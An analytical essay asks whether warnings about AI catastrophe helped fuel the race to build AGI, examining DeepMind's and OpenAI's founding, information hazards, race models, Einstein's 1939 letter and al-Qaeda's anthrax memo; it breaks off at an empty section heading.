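# Did Warnings About Advanced AI Help Create the Race to Build It?

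## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

AI risk advocacy is public or private argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that people should act to address the danger. As an organised effort, it dates to about 2000, when a few futurists debated the subject online. Prominent computer scientists and the heads of companies that build the most capable systems have since taken it up. Some of those executives and some of their early investors had read the first advocates' work or knew them personally. For years, people have therefore suspected that the advocates' warnings may have helped start the race to build advanced AI.

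On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped the London start-up DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable discussion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Yudkowsky presumably did not welcome the credit, since he is a self-taught theorist who, according to TIME (2023), has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could, and probably will, kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and by 2023 he wanted a total halt to the development of such systems. The newsletter that preserves Altman's wording, Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam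 Altman Posted* (2023), treated the exchange as a celebrity feud. It also reproduces a December 2022 statement by Yudkowsky that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. If his memory was right, any influence he had on the founding of OpenAI came through his writing or through other people.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Companies define it differently, some much more strictly than others. Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which also ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, describes AGI as a system that can do everything the human brain can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

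An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which includes futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Advocates think this is hard, partly because they believe a system would not become kinder merely by becoming more capable. Their standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which destroys humanity to get more raw material.

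A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. A capability demonstration is a working system, public or private, that shows AI doing something it could not do before. The most famous is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Demonstrations matter to this history because they are the obvious alternative to arguments as an explanation for why money and talent went into AI.

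The advocates have changed their name repeatedly. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, they first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, then switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller worries than extinction adopted the first label. The same thing then happened to the second label. Here, "AI risk advocacy" means their argument under any of these names. It does not include complaints about plagiarism, biased software or data centres' water use, although the same person may make both kinds of complaint.

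### Three versions of the claim

Altman's post runs together three claims of very different strength.

The weak version of the claim is that warnings influenced some of the founders. Hardly anyone disputes this. Roose writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to the 62-page record of that discussion. But people can be influenced by an idea and still do what they would have done anyway, so the weak version could be true of every founder in the industry even if all of their companies would have existed without the warnings.

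In the middle version, warnings changed who built AI, when they began, or whose money they used. Altman's remarks about DeepMind and OpenAI belong here. Because this claim is about particular decisions, documents and dates can be evidence for or against it. It could be true even if AI would have arrived on the same schedule without the warnings. Suppose an advocate introduced a start-up to its first investor, but a different investor would have come along a few months later. The introduction would have changed who owned shares in the company, and perhaps the company's character, but would have had little effect on the technology.

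The strong version of the claim is that warnings sped up AI as a whole, which is what "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" amounts to. Judging it requires an account of what would have happened without the warnings. The best argument for it is a chain of events. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor, and Google later bought DeepMind. OpenAI's backers then acted partly from fear that Google would control the technology, according to AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), and OpenAI's products set off a wider race. If that is right, one introduction had consequences far beyond the sum invested. But each step needs its own evidence, and the whole chain is less likely to hold than any one step.

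The strong version faces two further difficulties. The first is that the idea of thinking machines had many other promoters. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, lists the mathematician I. J. Good describing an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and the roboticist Hans Moravec arguing in 1998 that machines could reach human-level intelligence by 2040. Moravec looked forward to this, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books from 1999 and 2005 made the optimistic case. An ambitious programmer in 2010 could have learned from optimists that AGI might be possible.

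The other difficulty is that warnings may also have slowed things down. OpenAI at first held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and some talented people went into alignment research who might otherwise have worked on making systems more powerful. Anyone who defends the strong version has to subtract these effects, and nobody has a good measure of them. (Some alignment research may have made AI products more useful, in which case it belongs on the other side of the ledger.)

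### Sincerity is a separate question

Many people who connect warnings with money are making a different accusation, that the people giving the warnings don't mean them. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) comes close to this when it describes the doomers as "doing their best to accelerate" the catastrophe they predict. That wording adds intent to the causal claim.

The accusation gained force as executives joined in the warnings. In the spring of 2023, Elon Musk and other well-known technologists signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of systems (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). By the end of May, Altman was one of more than 300 signers of a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).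 In September 2026, people inside the industry raised a new round of alarms (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Critics replied quickly. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

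Alexander sorts such charges by the motive they allege: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. He thinks all three are plainly false. He points out that researchers with no stake in the companies are worried too. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in 2024, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some employees have also given up fortunes to speak freely. And company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, which Alexander cites the 2013 discussion to show.

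This is good evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell software, but it does not refute the causal claim. If anything, the 2013 record supports that claim, since it shows a future founder of a frontier laboratory talking at length with Yudkowsky years before the laboratory existed. Whether a warning is sincere does not determine whether it raises money. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) has no doubt that the insiders "do believe what they are saying", but he still counts another cycle of marketing hype among the results.

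### Four tests

For any particular decision, such as founding a company or writing a large cheque, there are four things to ask:

1. Had the person met the argument before deciding?
2. Did the decision follow the argument closely enough for a connection to be plausible?
3. Did the person give the argument as a reason at the time?
4. Does some other cause explain the decision equally well?

If a person never encountered the warnings, it is very unlikely that the warnings led them to build advanced AI, but exposure alone is weak evidence that they did. It also matters what the person read or heard. Until 2006 the Singularity Institute's stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so Yudkowsky's early readers were learning about AI from someone who hoped to build such a system himself. Some of them may have adopted his enthusiasm without accepting his warning.

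The reasons people gave at the time are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave later. Altman published two essays on machine intelligence in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and a forum user has since reprinted them as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. In the first, he explained why people should fear machine intelligence, and in the second, what they should do about it. The essays are much better evidence of what he thought in 2015 than a tweet from 2023, though he may have had other reasons for founding OpenAI besides fear.

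The question about other causes matters most and is the hardest to answer. For example, a founder might distrust Google with AI because he expects a misaligned superintelligence, because he dislikes monopolies, or because Google is a competitor. All of these would lead to the same decision, and even an honest founder might not know how much each contributed.

These are the main dates for the question about timing. Dates without a named source come from the *Timeline of AI safety*.

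- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2010: Yudkowsky introduces DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who becomes their first major investor (DT Next has the story).
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Google buys DeepMind.
- 2015: OpenAI starts, with the support of Altman and Musk.
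- 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees start Anthropic.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 3 February 2023: Altman credits Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI.
- Spring 2023: Technologists publish the letter asking for a moratorium and then the statement on extinction.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and 28 countries sign a declaration.
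- September 2026: Laboratories ask for help in slowing the race. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, answers that America cannot pause because China will not, as Axios reported.

### What each kind of source can show

Much of the history rests on people's recollections of their own past, including Altman's post. He wrote it for an audience more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, about a man who was publicly attacking his industry. He directly witnessed the decision to start OpenAI, but he was an outsider to DeepMind's funding. Repetition can also make such a source look stronger than it is. Roose and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* both quote the phrase about the "decision to start OpenAI", but Altman is the only witness behind both.

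Court testimony has the advantage that witnesses speak under oath and face hostile questions. But they are often parties to the dispute, and lawyers ask about what matters to the case. In a suit over broken promises, a founder has an incentive to recall his own motives as noble and his opponent's as greedy, and no one needs to establish whether a book or a blog post affected the pace of AI.

Private email is usually better evidence, because the writer did not expect strangers to read it. Court proceedings between Musk and Altman revealed a message Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. In it Altman discusses how to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Companies rarely put that sort of motive in a press release. But an email to a board is still an attempt to persuade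 it, and outsiders see a biased sample because litigants choose which messages to put before a court.

Investment figures record how much was invested and when, but not why. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI safety a priority, gave OpenAI $30 million. Concern about risk plainly had something to do with that grant, but even here the sum alone does not show whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, or what it would have done without it. The effect of the warnings is harder still to isolate for ordinary investors, because after 2022 they were hearing the warnings and using the products in the same months.

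A survey experiment is the only source on this list that can isolate cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, such as a warning about extinction or a neutral description of AI, and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, so researchers can attribute a large enough gap in the answers to the messages. But they usually measure opinions given minutes after reading, by people with no money at stake. Those opinions may be a fair guide to how the public reacts to a headline, but they are a poor guide to what a venture capitalist did in 2010 after meeting the founders of a start-up.

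## How could a warning about a technology attract money and effort to it?

People who warn about superintelligence claim that it is possible to build, perhaps soon, and would be enormously powerful. They also claim that its builders may be unable to control it. The warning needs both claims, since nobody has reason to fear a machine that is impossible or weak, but a listener can accept one without the other. Someone who had never taken AGI seriously may come away convinced that it is possible but much less convinced that its builders would lose control of it. Founders may be especially prone to this, because they tend to think they can solve problems that have defeated others. People who give this warning also describe alignment as a research problem, and a confident engineer may conclude that a good enough team would solve it.

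### Five routes from a warning to an investment

Most simply, a warning can draw attention to the technology. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, noted that someone who wants to do harm must search for a good method among a vast number of them. Experts who publicly discuss which attacks they fear most make that search shorter. He called this an attention hazard, and stressed that it exists even when the idea is already in print. A founder deciding what to work on also has to search, in his case for something valuable. If clever people have argued for years that one technology would matter more than all the others, he has a strong hint about where to look. Bostrom allowed that even thinking about existential risk, his own subject, could do more harm than good, though he hoped that on balance it helped.

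The race argument appeals to people who take the danger seriously. They reason that someone will build the technology whatever they do, that it matters enormously who builds it, and that they would be more careful than the others, so they should build it first. Altman used a version of this argument in 2015. The warning supplies the second premise, and the more harm a careless builder could do, the stronger the case for a careful one to start work. The other premises are weaker. Almost everyone thinks they are more careful than their rivals, and a new competitor may make the others hurry. People can also carry on after their reason for racing has gone. Bostrom recounts that many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join for that reason,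 but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany had failed.

Someone who hears a warning but has no interest in safety may simply want the power it describes. If a superintelligence could outwit all of humanity, whoever controlled one could presumably beat any rival company or army. This assumes that it would obey, which is exactly what the person giving the warning doubts. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark about the 2023 extinction statement, expected governments to reason this way and decide that they had better not let China build one first. But Bostrom argues that a country far ahead in weapons may do best to advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead, because its discoveries leak and its rivals soon copy them.

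Warnings also draw people into AI research. A gifted student who hears that AI will decide humanity's future has a reason to study machine learning, and most of what she learns will be useful both for building AI and for making it safe. Ordinary career incentives then help determine where she works. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly to build their reputations, and that this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. A warning could therefore bring someone into the field but have little influence on what she does there.

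The last route is respectability. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom noted that when a topic attracts cranks, able researchers and their sponsors stay away to protect their reputations. He counted this as a loss to society, since important subjects may go unstudied. When reputable academics discuss the dangers of superintelligence, they make the subject safer for other academics to study, but also make it less embarrassing to pitch or fund a company that hopes to build one. This can work even on investors who haven't read the academics' arguments, as long as they know that serious people are discussing the subject.

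### If the warnings are wrong

Bostrom defined information hazards as risks from *true* information. If superintelligence is impossible or very far off, warnings about it might still attract money, but for a different reason. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and spreads a technology's inflated claims. When a company says its product will transform the world and a critic replies that it will ruin the world, listeners hear what sound like two independent confirmations that the product is extremely powerful.

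Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. On Twitter, the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun recommended Vinsel's essay and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" (LeCun, 2023). LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which was building AI systems, and the word "imagined" assumes that the dangers aren't real, which is the point in dispute. Vinsel makes a broader complaint in a 2024 essay, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He objects that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study whatever new invention is attracting hype, rather than the things already hurting people.

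The term "criti-hype" fits the early AI risk advocates only loosely. In 2000 no large company was promising superintelligence, so the advocates had no sales pitch to echo. The nearest equivalent was the optimism of writers such as Kurzweil, who agreed with them about how powerful the technology would be but disagreed about how safe it would be.

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how shared forecasts direct funding. On this view, a forecast helps cause what it predicts. Once enough people expect a technology, funders create programmes for it, companies fear missing it, and scientists word their grant proposals to match. Justin Hendrix, introducing Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, said that spending trillions on AI "both requires this kind of hype and causes it". Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect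 Democracy* adds that many investors urge founders to describe their product as ambitiously as they can. A prediction of catastrophe can feed the same process, because pessimists and optimists both tell funders that the technology is coming.

But a technology can attract hype without warnings of catastrophe. A page from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science and technology, mentions governments announcing revolutions in AI, quantum technology, nanotechnology and cultured meat. Cultured meat did not need such warnings to be promoted this way. A boom is therefore poor evidence that warnings helped cause it.

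### An investor's arithmetic

Someone could believe much of a warning about AGI and still invest in building it. Suppose that $10 million buys 1% of a start-up that will be worth $50 billion if it builds AGI and nothing if it fails. Success would make the stake worth $500 million. An investor who puts the chance of success at 1% values the stake at $5 million and declines. Then he reads a warning that makes AGI seem more plausible, and he raises his estimate to 5%. He now values the stake at $25 million, so he buys it.

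The investor has so far ignored the danger. Let *q* be the chance that success leads to a disaster that wipes out the payoff. The stake is then worth $25 million × (1 − *q*), which stays above its $10 million price until *q* reaches 60%. If he thinks success has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, he still values the stake at $12.5 million and buys it.

With *q* at 50%, the overall chance of ruin is 2.5%. If ruin means the death of all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 200 million. In the investor's calculation, the same risk lowers the value of his shares by $12.5 million.

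The investor leaves harm to others out of his calculation because he does not pay for it. Economists call such harm an externality. He can lose no more than his $10 million, which he would also lose in an ordinary bankruptcy. Courts could in principle make a company pay for lesser disasters, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The investor would die too, and a prudent one might take that into account. But if he expects someone else to supply the money, declining to invest will not make him any safer.

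The example leaves out a lot, including the investor's conscience, his other opportunities and the likelihood that later funding rounds will dilute his share. It also leaves out that an investor who expects others to become excited about AGI can profit by selling them his shares, whatever he believes about the technology.

A warning gives no encouragement to someone who already put the chance of success at 5%, and can only raise his estimate of *q*. Someone who started at 1%, with no thought of ruin, and now accepts 5% will value the stake more than before unless the warning also persuades him that *q* is above 80%. This suggests that warnings should do most to attract money when few people believe the technology is possible, and less once people have seen it working.

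### What a race does to safety

Once investors have funded a project, its builders decide how carefully to proceed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision as a contest among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

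A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* on average, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those its AI is now more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). (If µ is at least *en*, they take full precautions.) This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only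 its own choice.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ = 1, for three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, and adding teams usually does the same. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know they are behind, or know that a rival is close,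 have more reason to take risks. In his later paper on openness, Bostrom also worried that sharing code and scientific results could make the competition so close that the winner would have no time for safety methods that slowed its work.

The model holds the number of teams fixed, so it cannot show whether warnings bring new teams into the race, only what could happen if they did. In the bottom row, three extra teams raise the risk from 50% to 80%, even in the safest of the three conditions. Defenders of the race argument can fairly object that the teams in the model all have the same preferences, while their whole case depends on one team being more careful than the rest. But the teams in the model cut corners even though each one counts a disaster as a total loss.

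Warnings could also raise or lower *e*, the enmity between teams. A founder convinced that the winner will rule the world has more reason to fear a rival's victory. But if the same warning convinces several teams that they face a common danger, they may find it easier to merge or agree on limits, which are among the remedies Armstrong and colleagues propose.

### When should a warning put people off?

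Advocates generally hope to discourage reckless development, and a warning can do that by leading to regulation. If the investor in the example expects a better than 60% chance that the government will ban the product once it works, he should decline to invest even if he thinks ruin is impossible. A warning can also stigmatize the work, so that good engineers avoid it and funders find it embarrassing, which is the reverse of the respectability route. Or it can deter people directly by making them fear for themselves.

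Deterrence works best when the punishment falls on whoever makes the decision. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* notes that a government that gave a terrorist group a biological weapon would risk massive retaliation if anyone found out, and there was no evidence that any government had done it. AI investors face no comparable risk of punishment for their investments.

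Warnings are likely to discourage more work on a technology than they attract when listeners already believe it is possible and the people deciding whether to build it would bear the harm. They are also more likely to discourage work when only a few parties could build the technology and each can see what the others are doing, because then one party's restraint does not simply let another build it first. A third favorable condition is that the technology has few uses apart from the dangerous one. AI does not fit this condition well, since a company can sell a system for office work long before anyone knows whether its successors will be safe.

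Even condemning a weapon can encourage a country to build it. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), when countries renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began developing its own. But censorship can also make an idea more alluring, and people who have heard nothing about a danger cannot prepare for it.

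### Einstein's letter

The best-known warning that seemed to start a weapons programme is the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard helped him draft. Earlier that year, Szilard had asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot not to publish work on chain reactions in uranium.

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that uranium might soon become "a new and important source of energy". He also warned that it might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling it. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, presented the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt acted because he believed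 America could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs. On 19 October he wrote back to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate.

So far this is a clear example of the race argument, but the money was slow to follow. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the government first spent $6,000, in February 1940, and private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940. As late as July 1941, the National Academy of Sciences could not promise any immediate applications in its review. That same month a British group, the MAUD Committee, reported that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt in October. The uranium programme's proposed budget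 for 1943 was more than $80 million.

Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital". Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others and the committee he set up failed to persuade the officials who mattered that a bomb was worth building. The timing and size of the funding support Wellerstein's view. The letter's general warning led to a committee and $6,000, and the great increase in spending came after the MAUD report estimated in detail that a bomb would work and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. But the MAUD report was still only an argument. Nobody had exploded a bomb, so the case does not show that governments wait for a working system.

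The race also turned out to be largely imaginary. The German programme never came close to a weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum, and by 1945 Szilard was circulating a petition because he feared what America would do with the bomb. AI risk advocates have taken an interest in him. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page case study by Katja Grace. She wanted to check the story that Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and to look for lessons about AI.

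The parallel with AI is limited. Einstein and Szilard wrote privately to Roosevelt to ask for more research, whereas most AI risk advocates wanted caution or a halt and published their warnings for anyone to read. Roosevelt could also want a bomb without dismissing any warning that it might escape his control, because a bomb does not choose its own targets.

### Al-Qaeda's memo

In 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One held a message about biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention," he wrote, because the enemy kept expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials. The message plainly describes an attention hazard,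 and it is strong evidence of causation because al-Zawahiri gave the reason privately and at the time.

He may have been thinking of a warning from November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests this as a possible source and mentions an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag was found in Afghanistan.

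Lewis and colleagues state that American concern prompted al-Qaeda's programme, which is probably too strong. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, the demonstration of a weapon prompted the interest that the memo attributes to a warning. Al-Qaeda also had a committee on weapons of mass destruction within the structure it formalised in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to this longstanding ambition. The accounts are compatible if Western warnings directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons, which is the effect Bostrom described.

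Al-Qaeda turned its attention to biological weapons but made little progress. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. The group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion in 2001, and an Indonesian microbiologist it later approached refused to help.

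Al-Qaeda wanted to kill people, so the danger itself attracted al-Zawahiri, and he could accept the whole warning. An AI founder usually wants a useful product, and has to believe that he can avoid the catastrophe. The two also differ in how much they needed to be told. Lewis and colleagues reason that publicising an easily discovered idea does little to help sophisticated actors, who would have found it anyway, but helps unsophisticated ones much more. The founders of AI companies were mostly sophisticated, and they could also read the optimists. For them, a warning was more likely to affect how urgent or respectable the project seemed, or who would fund it, than to give them the idea.

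## Did early risk advocates help DeepMind get funded?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Several of its investors before Google bought it in 2014 knew the AI risk advocates well. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, had supported the Singularity Institute since 2005. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, and Elon Musk invested later, and both said they did so because they feared AI. Legg had known Yudkowsky's ideas since 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible.

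### What Legg heard in 2000

Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the institute. At first he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than any human would also understand better what was right, so he saw little reason to delay building one. Over the next few years he decided this was wrong and that a superintelligence would be kind only if its designers worked out how to make it kind. He harshly criticized his younger self in autobiographical posts from 2008.

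In 2000, Legg was a software engineer. He credits a talk Yudkowsky gave that year with making him take superintelligence seriously, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). If the talk resembled what Yudkowsky was writing at the time, he argued for building superintelligence and treated its dangers as secondary.

Legg's other early influence, Kurzweil, was also an enthusiast. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he first gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier. He believed the forecast enough to go back to university, and began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. Although this account is a recollection, he gave the same forecast in a 2011 interview, years before ChatGPT.

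Yudkowsky probably helped turn Legg towards AGI, but as a promoter of the technology rather than as a risk advocate. Kurzweil was promoting it to far more readers, and Legg might well have turned to AGI without the talk.

### What Legg said about the danger

By the end of his doctorate Legg was giving warnings himself. His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly a mathematical study of AIXI, an idealised agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computing power, but Legg used it as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine. Nothing in the mathematics makes the agent take people's welfare into account. In his closing pages Legg wrote that such a machine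 would come close to having absolute power, and that people should prepare early, because once it seemed imminent they would have no time to think the matter through. He also thought that good preparation could bring great prosperity.

The advocates approved of Legg. *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), a notice for a lecture of the same name, mentions that he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute after finishing his doctorate. He gave the lecture to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009, with David Wood as chair. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a million billion operations a second, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a type of neural network, and understand fairly well how the brain learns from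 reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktops. But there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the institute's name for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

Wood considered trying to move researchers from AGI into safety, but he thought this would be very difficult because they worked independently in many countries. He also considered hoping that AGI would take longer, but thought that reckless. Legg instead helped start one of the groups he had predicted on his slide, within about a year.

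His reason, given in the 2011 interview, was that nobody could make a machine safe without understanding what sort of machine it would be, so abstract work on safety would remain shaky until researchers had a concrete understanding of AGI. This is a serious argument, but also a convenient one for someone building AGI. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of engineered diseases. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

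The warning therefore neither created Legg's ambition nor stopped him, but it did affect what he looked for in colleagues. TIME reports that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how they reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". Legg thought being comfortable with such ideas was an important quality in a recruit, so these conversations presumably helped select people who took AGI seriously enough to build it.

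### Thiel's $2.25 million

In 2010 a company with that goal was very hard to finance. *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by a start-up investor, lists the obvious objections: DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no path to revenue. The writer says he would have turned it down too. He also lists the founder's lack of experience, which is unfair to Hassabis, who had run a video-game company for several years.

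Thiel was a more promising prospect. He had made his fortune at PayPal and as the first outside investor in Facebook. He was also an early funder of MIRI, as *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* notes, and had helped start the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of neural-network research, they hoped to meet Thiel there because they needed a backer willing to ignore what almost any professor would have told him about AGI. Yudkowsky introduced them at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to Thiel about chess instead of his company, and Thiel invited them back to make their pitch. His firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.25 million.

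The introduction alone was perhaps not worth much, since two speakers at the conference could probably have met one of its main patrons at his own party without help. The conference mattered more. The institute had spent years bringing together people who thought superintelligence was possible, including at least one very rich person, and it let two unknown researchers from London speak at the conference. Outside that circle, their plan sounded absurd. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded is fair if it refers to all of this work.

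There is less evidence that the warnings themselves moved Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby says in his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian. Thiel's partner Luke Nosek was the main enthusiast at Founders Fund. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Nosek championed the company when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets.

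Thiel's later conduct also suggests that he was an ordinary investor. By late 2012 he was unwilling to put more money into DeepMind, which he considered too expensive and too mainstream. Someone who had invested to keep a dangerous technology in good hands would have had more reason to keep investing as it became more powerful. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes recordings of a September 2025 lecture in which he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky as an example. He may have felt differently in 2010, but nothing he is known to have said at the time suggests that he invested out of fear.

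### Investors who were afraid

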